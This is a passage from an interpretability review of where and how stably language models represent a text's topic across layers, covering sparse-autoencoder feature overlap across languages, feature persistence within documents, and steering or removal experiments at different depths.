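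Isolating topic would require comparing different sentences on the same topic, such as reports on an injured skier and a tennis final. FLORES+ would allow this because it tags each sentence by topic. Of the 300 sentences, 91 are about travel and 22 are about sport. Even then, a sentence of 20 words can't show whether the signal stays the same over a long document.

The results also come from a single token in each sentence. Most of the sentences presumably end in a full stop, which is the same token in English and Russian. This may be why the overlap starts higher and drops in the first layer or two. The overlap may also rise towards the middle partly because information about skiing takes some layers to reach the full stop, as in Bogdan's experiment with filler text.

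The late decline is ambiguous for a similar reason. After the full stop, an English text usually continues in English and a Russian text in Russian, so features for the next word should differ near the output even if both vectors still contain the topic. Karne notes that the late drops for script and language are consistent with a shift towards next-token prediction, but makes no strong claim about them. Averaging over all tokens could help check this, but the overlap of mean-pooled vectors changed erratically from layer to layer and didn't clearly separate related texts from the baselines.

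When text is reworded within English, the overlap is roughly the same in every layer, so the middle layers have no clear advantage. The triplet test of wording against meaning also showed no middle-layer peak with last-token vectors. The paraphrases keep names, numbers and technical terms, which may raise the overlap in early layers. Still, the contrast with the Russian comparison suggests that the peak depends more on language than on wording.

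Karne cites *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) and *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025) for the finding that, in multilingual models, sentences with the same meaning in different languages converge in a shared space in the middle layers. In the late layers, their vectors specialise towards the output language. If topic follows this pattern, a topic probe trained on English should transfer to Russian best from the middle layers. But the late layers could still represent topic equally well within each language. An English text on finance needs English words for finance and a Russian text needs Russian ones, but a probe trained on both languages might detect the topic in either.

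How much a change of script alters the active features also seems to depend on how common the new script is for that language. Verma and colleagues (2026), also cited by Karne, found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of features, but that for Serbian most features stay the same. Karne attributes this to training data, in which Serbian is ordinarily written in Latin script but the artificial Latin versions of most other languages rarely appear.

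### Single features break more easily than sets

The overlap score doesn't show what the shared features represent, so Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose automatic label describes content. Labels such as "Olympic athletes", "tourism" and "diseases and conditions" are much closer to topics. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, which provides them for four of the model's layers.

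If such a feature tracks its concept, it should also be active for every other version of the sentence. The table shows how often it wasn't. The last column is the number of selected cases divided by the 300 sentences.

| Layer (relative depth) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Selected features per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (0.26) | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
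| 31 (0.50) | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 7.5 |
| 40 (0.65) | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 7.1 |
| 53 (0.85) | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 4.6 |

For unrelated sentences, the same features are inactive 77 to 96% of the time, so they are fairly selective.

Which layer is the most stable depends on the change being tested. For English rewording, it is layer 53, the deepest of the four, which has half the miss rate of layer 16. For Serbian, layer 53 is the worst, especially in Cyrillic. Layer 31, halfway up the stack, is the best or close to the best in every column and has about twice as many selected features as layer 16. These results modestly support the middle layers, but the feature counts depend on which labels a language model classifies as content. With labels from a different model, layer 40 has the most selected features.

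The English figures overstate the features' stability at every depth. Karne produced the Russian paraphrases by translating the English ones, so a feature selected on a Russian paraphrase has in effect already passed a test on the content of the English one. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, because neither was used to select features. The ratio of misses in Cyrillic to misses in Latin rises from 1.02 at layer 16 to 1.35 at layer 53.

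Karne suspects that the amount of training data explains the order of the languages. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. On Serbian pages, Latin script is more common than Cyrillic. Karne speculates that deeper layers may therefore respond most reliably to the forms the model has seen most often.

The topic can still be present when a feature is missing. If the feature for Olympic athletes is inactive but a more general sport feature is active, a topic probe could still succeed. Some labels are also wrong for the sentences. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept in only 58% of the sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active for the English version of a sentence about prisoners' demands.

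### Topic crossed with form

In Karne's sentences, meaning stays the same while form changes. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, also compares how strongly texts group by topic and by form. It uses 688 short texts in seven categories, including mathematics, Python and conversation. Most ideas appear in three forms that differ in how many symbols they use. For example, a calculation might appear as a formula, in words and in a sentence.

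Individual features mostly responded to a text's form rather than its topic. The study identified specialist features, which respond much more strongly to one kind of text than to others, and compared the specialists for different forms of the same topic. Their average Jaccard overlap was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs had no specialist in common. This method may exaggerate the role of form, because a feature that responds equally to formulas and prose is less likely to count as a specialist for either.

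The full lists of feature activations were more similar when texts shared a topic. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for texts on the same topic in different forms, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. The study gives two sets of figures for Gemma, and the gap between same-topic and different-topic texts is 0.13 in both.

In GPT-2 Small, this grouping appeared at every layer the study tested (6, 8, 10 and 11 of 12). In Gemma, the study tested layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of 42 and found topic grouping only at layer 41, the last one, which is the opposite of what the three-part claim predicts.

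The Gemma result deserves caution, however. Each text activated between 7 and 38% of Gemma's features, compared with about 1% in GPT-2 Small. Sharing this many features makes all texts look similar and could hide topic groups in the lower layers. The categories are also not topics in the ordinary sense, since "formal" and "conversational" are styles, and a formal text can be about sport or finance.

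### How long a feature lasts within a document

A topic signal should last longer than a sentence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with ordinary SAEs before introducing its own method. For a feature $j$, let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the projection of the vector at token $t$ onto the feature's direction. The measure of persistence is how much of the increase at an active token remains $\tau$ tokens later:

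$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]} .$$

Suppose the projection onto a finance direction averages 1 over all text and 5 at tokens where the feature is active. If it averages 3 when measured 32 tokens later, then $R_j(32) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$.

The researchers compared natural documents with sequences of sentences from different documents. Persistence fell roughly as a power of the distance $\tau$ in tokens, as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and about $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the shuffled sequences. On these curves, persistence at 256 tokens is about 17% of its one-token value in natural documents and less than 1% in the shuffled sequences. The vectors therefore contain signals that last well beyond a sentence and don't come from smoothing in the method. Topic isn't the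 only such signal, because the documents include computer code and academic papers, and features for code or academic style would also persist.

These measurements cover layer 8 of the 12-layer Pythia 160M and layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They show persistence around the middle of each model, but not whether it is stronger there than elsewhere.

A persistent SAE gives each feature a running state $h_j$ in addition to its activation $a_j$ at the current token:

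$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} .$$

The decoder rebuilds the model's vector from the running states. Training sets each $\lambda_j$ to the value between 0 and 0.999 that makes the reconstruction most accurate, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should be slow. An activation loses half its influence after $\log 0.5 / \log \lambda_j$ tokens.

Most features retain little of their state from one token to the next. The median $\lambda_j$ in Pythia 160M is about 0.13, which means only about an eighth of the state carries over. Even the slow features decay quickly. An activation loses half its influence in about 8 tokens for a cosmology feature in Gemma ($\lambda_j = 0.918$) and in about 2 tokens for a Pythia feature about ethnic discrimination ($\lambda_j = 0.703$). Such features can stay high through a long passage only if the model's vectors keep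 activating them.

The slow features are still good at identifying topic. The researchers joined exam questions from different academic subjects and trained a probe to name the subject at each token. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a token from the right subject above one from another subject, where guessing gives 0.5. In Gemma, the slowest 1% of features reached 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for the whole dictionary. Selecting features by their learned persistence can therefore find topic features without topic labels.

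Simple averaging helps just as much when the probe can use every feature. The researchers applied a running average with $\lambda = 0.9$ to all the features of an ordinary SAE. The AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.91, higher than the persistent SAE's 0.83, although the averaged features reconstructed the model's vectors poorly. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the AUC was only 0.87, perhaps because the average still contained too much of the previous subject after each change. A short average can evidently make an uneven topic signal fairly steady, so a monitor can work well on a layer where the signal varies a lot between tokens.

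In one sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of the slow features at different tokens, after subtracting the sequence average. For the activations, the similarity was 0.17 between tokens on the same subject and 0.14 between tokens on different subjects, a gap of 0.03. For the running states, the gap was 0.57. Slow features tend to be active at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features tend to be active at nouns. The model may therefore update its topic signal mainly at the boundaries between clauses and sentences.

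### Groups of features that follow a subject

A topic can also persist through a group of features that are active at different tokens. To find such groups, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* counts how often two features are active within 16 tokens of each other and divides that count by the one expected by chance. Each feature's partners are the eight features with which it has the highest ratios. The paper presents three groups from Pythia 160M, which concern sport, clinical studies and family. They were chosen as clear examples, so they don't show how common topic groups are.

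The researchers then followed each 256-token passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For every feature active in the first passage, they measured how active its partners were in the new document. The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for all 256 tokens measured. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar persistence and activity showed none.

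The result shows that the group of features keeps responding to the subject throughout the new document. It doesn't show that the model retained the subject from the first passage for 256 tokens, because a new document about biology, for example, can activate biology features on its own. The result also suggests that a single feature is a poor measure of how long a topic signal lasts, since one feature may become inactive while others in the group stay active.

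The test covers only layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Repeating it at every layer would directly compare how stable topic information is at different depths. This would be fairer than following single features if some layers divide topics more finely than others.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* assigns 20% of the features to a high-level group in advance and trains them to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens. When the persistent SAE researchers retrained this design on their own two layers, the high-level features didn't clearly last longer than the others. In Pythia, they changed more abruptly, with a smoothness score of 0.18 compared with 0.11 for the others, where lower is smoother. In Gemma, they were smoother, at 0.10 compared with 0.15. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, but the results suggest that a feature's assigned role is an unreliable guide to how long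 it lasts.

### Features that switch layers

A topic signal could be steady from token to token and still take a different form at each layer. Training a separate SAE on each layer makes this hard to study, because feature 500 at layer 10 has no relation to feature 500 at layer 11. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training one SAE on the vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. The paper applies this method mainly to Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

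A feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer could differ between tokens. Suppose a finance feature is active only at layer 4 for "loan" and only at layer 10 for "dividend". The variance of the layer number is 0 for each token alone, but across both tokens the mean layer is 7 and the variance is 9. A feature that seems to span many layers in a large corpus may therefore be active at only one layer for any given token.

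Lawson and colleagues measured how much the layer at which a feature is active varies, using 10 million tokens. When they pooled the tokens, the average variance for a single feature was 54 to 88% of the variance over all features, so features were spread over much of the stack. At a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its pooled variance. The pooled spread was generally wider in larger models, whose neighbouring layers also have more similar vectors.

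To account for changes of coordinates between layers, the researchers also trained SAEs on vectors translated by the tuned lens. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers at a single token, but the overall pattern changed little.

The SAE's design may also make features seem less persistent. It keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector, after rescaling the vectors to a common spread. Suppose a topic component has length 5 at two layers, while the whole vector grows from length 10 to length 50. The component's share falls from a half to a tenth, and the topic feature may no longer be among the 32 strongest. The topic would then be missing from the SAE's output even though it was still in the vector. Lawson and colleagues say that the drift of representations, and possibly the growing size of each layer's changes, make it harder to find meaningful features this way.

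They don't separate topic features from others, so their figures can't show whether topic persists longer than average or whether it does so in the middle layers.

### Directions that turn

The direction that separates two classes can also be tracked without an SAE. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) does this for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, in 29 models. The method computes a difference-of-means direction from last-token vectors at every layer, then divides the layers into segments. Each segment contains one peak of the separation score $S(l)$ and ends at the low points between peaks. On average, a concept has 2.21 segments in a model.

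The directions rotate a lot within these segments. The cosine between the first and last layer of a concept's main segment averages 0.285, and in 15% of cases it is below 0.1. Estimation noise alone would lower the cosine only to about 0.97. A probe from a segment's first layer would therefore often do badly at its last layer, even if the concept were readable at both.

Much of this turning may follow the general drift of the residual stream. In a 24-layer model, an average segment covers about 11 layers. Over ten layers of Pythia 410M, the estimated cosine between the residual stream vectors themselves was similarly low, at about 0.35. The comparison is rough because the models and vectors differ, but it gives no reason to think concept directions are much steadier than the vectors that contain them.

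Henry calls the direction at the end of a segment "settled". Its cosine with the direction at the next layer averages 0.906, but this average is inflated because 493 of the 1,091 segments end at the final layer. These have no next layer, so the method compares the final layer with itself and records a cosine of 1. The other 598 segments average 0.828, an angle of about 34 degrees. Henry notes that the comparison covers only one step and doesn't show whether the direction persists to the output.

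Settled directions also made better probes than directions from the layer where separation peaks, winning 341 of 493 comparisons. But when Henry compared them with directions from other layers at a similar depth, they won only 263 of 493, about what chance would produce. The advantage therefore comes from using later layers, not from the direction having settled, and for these concepts the best layer for a probe tends to be later than the one that separates the classes best.

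Among the 17 concepts, the directions for formality and credibility turned least from layer to layer. Formality, like topic, is a property of a whole text that shows in its vocabulary, so topic directions might also be steadier than average. To test this, one could fit a sport-minus-finance direction at each layer and apply it unchanged at all the others. If a direction worked across many consecutive layers, anywhere in the model, that would be evidence that it persists.

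## Interventions: steering and removing topic at different depths

A topic direction can persist across many layers without affecting what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers change the residual stream along that direction while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unchanged run.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a topic direction at one layer, usually at every token position:

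$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} + \alpha\, \hat d_l ,$$

where $\hat d_l$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the direction stands for finance, a neutral prompt should now lead to text about money. Removal subtracts whatever the vector has along the direction:

$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} - (h_{l,t}\cdot \hat d_l)\, \hat d_l .$$

The researcher removes finance information from the model's activations and measures how much worse the model predicts finance text. To remove an SAE feature, researchers usually subtract the feature's activation times its decoder direction.

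Setting the projection to zero can remove too much. Suppose it averages 6 in finance texts and 4 in all others. Hardly any text then has a projection of zero, and the model may fail simply because the edited vector is unusual. Setting the projection to 5 everywhere removes the difference between the topics and keeps the part they share.

The strength of a steering edit has to suit the layer. If residual vectors have length 20 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 20, adding a vector of length 40 overwhelms those at layer 5 but barely changes those at layer 20. Many studies therefore multiply a common steering factor by the largest activation along the steering direction at each layer. An outlier, such as a very long first-token vector, could make this scale far too large for ordinary tokens. *Steering Awareness* (2025) rescales its vectors to the same length when it compares ways of extracting them,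 so that they differ only in direction.

Intervention experiments also need a control that uses random directions of the same size, because any large edit changes the output. Researchers also have to score fluency, because steering strongly towards finance can make the model repeat the word "loan" over and over, and that output would score highly on a simple count of topic words.

### Detection and steering at the same layers

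In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering at one middle and one late layer in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The relative depths of these layers are 0.38 and 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.48 and 0.74 in the larger one. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of its SAE features and used a language model to write texts with and without each concept.

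To test steering, they gave the model ten general instructions per concept. A language model judge gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5+0.5+1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. They chose the steering factor using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

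Each table cell gives the result for the middle layer, then the late layer. Detection scores are AUCs. ReFT-r1 is a direction the researchers trained jointly for detection and steering.

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948, 0.946 | 0.955, 0.921 | 0.297, 0.178 | 0.322, 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940, 0.946 | 0.933, 0.942 | 0.095, 0.091 | 0.108, 0.099 |
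| ReFT-r1 | 0.952, 0.965 | 0.966, 0.869 | 0.633, 0.509 | 0.630, 0.401 |
| SAE feature | 0.735, 0.755 | 0.631, 0.659 | 0.177, 0.151 | 0.191, 0.140 |
| Prompting | 0.910, 0.921 | 0.940, 0.943 | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 |

With the difference of means, detection is nearly as good in the late layer as in the middle one, but steering is 40% worse in the smaller model and 51% worse in the larger one. The drop doesn't seem to be due to harder concepts in the late layer. The two layers have different sets of concepts, but prompting, which doesn't act on any particular layer, scores about the same on both sets.

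The linear probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but it hardly steers the model at all. High detection accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a method steers, even within a single layer.

These results concern topic only indirectly. Wu and colleagues note that the labels behind their concepts often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract content. Word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the same detection test. Because the comparison covers only two layers per model, it can't show where steering works best or how early layers would perform.

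### Features that respond to words and features that produce them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest that many SAE features steer badly because researchers choose them by the texts that activate them. They applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction to get the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures what happens when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,":

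$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern is reversed. In between, both scores are low.

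Steering with the two types of feature has different effects. A layer 8 feature that responds to "primary" had no visible effect at low strength, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that scored high on both measures often triggered collocations. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about lenses. Steering with an early word feature may therefore act like changing the input text, which later layers continue with whatever usually follows.

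Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering. Without a filter, steered texts of at most 20 tokens contained on average about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens belonging to the feature. With the strictest filter, they contained 1.1 to 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve steering. Features in late layers averaged about 0.8 without a filter and improved to the same level, so depth explains only part of the gain.

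The middle layers may contain topic features despite their low scores, because both scores depend on the same 20 tokens. Suppose a finance feature is active throughout articles on banking, and amplifying it slightly raises the probability of several hundred finance words. Its activating tokens would include many words outside the 20, and none of the 20 would gain much probability right after "In my experience,". The feature would score low on both measures even though amplifying it could turn a whole paragraph towards finance.

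Arad and colleagues also repeated the *AxBench* test on the larger model's SAE features. Without a filter, the middle layer scored 0.293 and the late layer 0.387, the reverse of the original benchmark's order. With a fairly strict filter, the middle layer came first again, at 0.546 against 0.470. Arad and colleagues suspect that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores are higher than the original ones. The ranking of the two layers is therefore not reliable for SAE features.

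Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features more directly by topic. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag each post with subjects like "baseball". They measured the share of tokens in each post at which a feature was active, then matched features to the tags that this share predicted best. They then fixed the chosen feature at a high value while Gemma 2 9B responded to instructions.

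For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning used as a reference in *AxBench*. Adding a filter for high output scores improved the results only modestly. The researchers had tuned their method on layer 32 (relative depth 0.76) and then applied it to layer 17 (0.40) to test whether it generalised. Features that track the subject of a whole document can evidently also change the subject of new text, which fits the view of SAE features as thematic components. But choosing features by activity alone isn't always enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the most effective.

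### Steering a theme layer by layer

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, steered the theme of generated text at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. To follow a theme through separately trained SAEs, they matched each feature with the most similar one in the next SAE. For a feature with decoder direction $w$, the match is

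$$j = \arg\max_k \; w \cdot w_k^{\text{next}} ,$$

where all directions have length 1, so the dot product is the cosine. Chaining these matches from layer to layer gives a path that they call a flow graph. They also matched features with the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks, to see where a feature comes from.

Features were carried over from the layer below most often in the late layers, so by this measure they persist best there rather than in the middle third. In layers 0 to 5, their origins were often unclear. The share of active features whose only active match was in the previous layer's residual stream was fairly steady across layers 6 to 15 and began to rise at layer 16. After layer 18, the feedforward blocks added fewer new features.

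In the removal experiment, the prompt asked about the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics, and the aim was to keep scientific concepts out of the answer. The researchers started from ten features on subjects such as dark matter and particle physics, nine of them in layers 18 to 24, and added their matches in other layers. They rescaled the features by a factor $r$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i a_i w_i ,$$

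where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Setting $r = 0$ removes the features. With $r = -2$, a feature with an activation of 10 ends up at −20, so negative values push the text away from the theme.

GPT-4o mini scored the answers for theme and coherence. Stronger negative values of $r$ worked better and made the best single layer for removing a theme an earlier one. With weaker values, the effect was spread over many layers. Editing all layers from 0 up to a chosen one worked better than editing the chosen layer alone. Laptev and colleagues suggest that when an edit removes topic information early, later layers can repair the damage to general language quality.

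They also added themes to text that followed the prompt "I think". For each of four themes, including weddings and religion, they started from one feature at layer 12 (relative depth 0.46), but the best layer was sometimes a different one. Steering several layers at once usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. In another test, on the theme of research methods, the best layer was layer 5 (0.19), although the ten features they started from were all in layers 12 to 25.

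This experiment comes much closer to testing topic than most steering studies do, but it doesn't identify a single best region. It is also small, with only one prompt per task. The flow graphs supply different numbers of features at different layers, and the researchers say they did not properly tune the settings for the layer 5 result. The baseline is steering with the starting features, which doesn't show how much a random edit of the same size would disturb the text at each depth.

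### Deleting features for single words

A larger removal study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined features for words rather than topics, each tied to one vocabulary item and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these features are in the first layer, which supports the early part of the three-part claim. In Gemma models they are spread over the first five layers.

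The researchers deleted such features one at a time, wherever they were active, and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. As a control, they deleted a random feature from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's. They tested every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in total. In 178 of them, deleting the word's own feature lowered the word's score significantly more than deleting the control did.

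The effect on the output grew with depth. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers. The last two columns give the total disturbance in later layers, measured by the change in their logit lens readings after deletion.

| Model and SAE type | Change in score, early | Change in score, late | Later disturbance, early | Later disturbance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
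| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that early features matter through the layers that follow, and late features through their direct effect on the output. The evidence for the claim about early features is weaker than it appears from the table. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers above it as one in the last quarter. If the totals add up the effects on all later layers, this difference alone would produce about the same ratios as most of those in the table.

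The growing effect on the output is also partly an artefact. Most single-word features promote their own word under the logit lens, so deleting one just below the output matrix directly lowers that word's score. But in eight of nine checks, deleting these features did more damage than deleting other features equally well aligned with a word's embedding, so this alignment doesn't explain the whole effect.

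The results also depended on the SAE. In the two models with LlamaScope SAEs, the word kept a rank close to its original one in 96 to 98% of cases after the deletion, apparently because other features carried the same information. A depth curve for deleted topic features could also vary between SAEs. It might have a different shape from the curve for single words, since a finance feature would affect many words a little instead of one word a lot.

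### Why the best layer for steering can differ from the best layer for reading

For a small edit, the change in the final vector at the same position is roughly

$$\Delta h_L \approx \alpha\, \frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}\, \hat d_l .$$

The derivative describes how the remaining layers transform the edit. They can amplify it, shrink it or turn it into something else, no matter how easily a probe can read the topic at layer $l$.

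No later layers process an edit made at the last layer. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the edit adds a fixed amount to each word's score, regardless of context. If it adds 3 to the score of every finance word, the odds of those words increase by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. After "she signed a", their total probability rises from 5% to 51%. After "as a matter of", it rises from 0.1% to 2%, and "fact" remains the most likely next word. A late edit can therefore raise the odds of topic words without changing what the text is about. If the edit adds 10 instead, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000. Finance words then reach 96% even after "as a matter of", and the model writes about finance but no longer forms proper sentences.

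A middle-layer edit passes through many more blocks than a late one. Those blocks can combine it with the grammar of the sentence and raise the score of "loan" only where a noun fits. Later positions can also attend to the edited vectors. *AxBench* has some evidence for this difference. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose with the steering factor and then fell, while in the later layers it kept rising more or less steadily, as expected if the edit acts directly on word scores. The distinction isn't absolute, because a finance word produced by a late edit becomes input to the model, which may then continue on that subject by itself.

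*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers from layer 40, in the middle of a plateau in probe accuracy, so that half the network can still act on the edit. *Steering Awareness* injects its vectors at about two thirds of the depth, citing earlier work on where such vectors most influence meaning.

In published sweeps over layers, steering too early often does little, but the best depth varies. In *TopoSteer* (2026), early edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model left performance near the baseline, editing layer 15 improved it, and editing some other layers made it worse. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports best layers from 8 to 21 for four tasks in three models. In its Llama model, the best layer was 10 for refusal and 20 for toxicity. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a concept tested at one fixed layer can look hard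 to steer only because the layer or the strength is wrong for it. The same applies to topics, so a comparison at layer 20 alone could underrate some topics relative to others.

### Do effective edits show a representation in use?

Adding a random direction at a middle layer doesn't make the model write about finance, even though it passes through just as many later layers as a topic direction added there. When Gong and colleagues replaced one inferred concept with another, random directions of the same size rarely produced the matching answer. The later layers must therefore respond to the specific direction, and a natural explanation is that they normally use it to determine the topic.

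Layers where a concept is easy to read also tend to steer well, which supports this view. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) projected training examples onto the difference of means at each layer and calculated $d'$, a version of Henry's separation score that counts only the spread along that line. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy, in three models on multiple-choice questions. Steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the gain available at the best of 22 layers. Choosing the best of the top three layers achieved 97%, and the method worked about as well on free text. Robertson and colleagues found a similar relation using the agreement among difference vectors from 500 contrasting pairs. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well, and searching only the top 15 reduced the number of trials needed by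 about 40%.

These are behaviours, not topics, and Hundia and colleagues tested only layers 10 to 31. They compare their chosen layers with the full sweep but not with three random layers, which might also do well if the curve is flat. For topic, the diffusion model MDLM is a partial counterexample, because edits in layers 5 to 7 completely controlled the topic although probes read it best in layer 11. *AxBench* is another for concepts in general, because detection stayed level while steering fell.

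Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a strong signal along a direction. It doesn't show that they depend on the much weaker signal in ordinary text, or that the topic is more stable in the steered layer than in others. To test whether they depend on the weaker signal, one could remove it by setting the topic component to its average at every position in a middle layer, then measure the loss on topic-dependent words in ordinary finance text. If the model reads the topic from that direction, removal should raise the loss on "loan" in the earlier finance example by up to 0.67 and hardly change the loss on "fact" after "as a matter of". Removing random directions of similar variance should hardly change either loss.

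If strong steering works but removing the middle-layer direction leaves the loss on "loan" unchanged, either the model responds to that direction without relying on it for this text, or the topic is also present in other directions. A new probe, trained after the removal, can distinguish these cases. If the probe still detects the topic, the removal was incomplete and more directions have to be removed. If the probe fails and the loss still doesn't rise, the direction is useful for steering, but the model doesn't need it to predict finance text.
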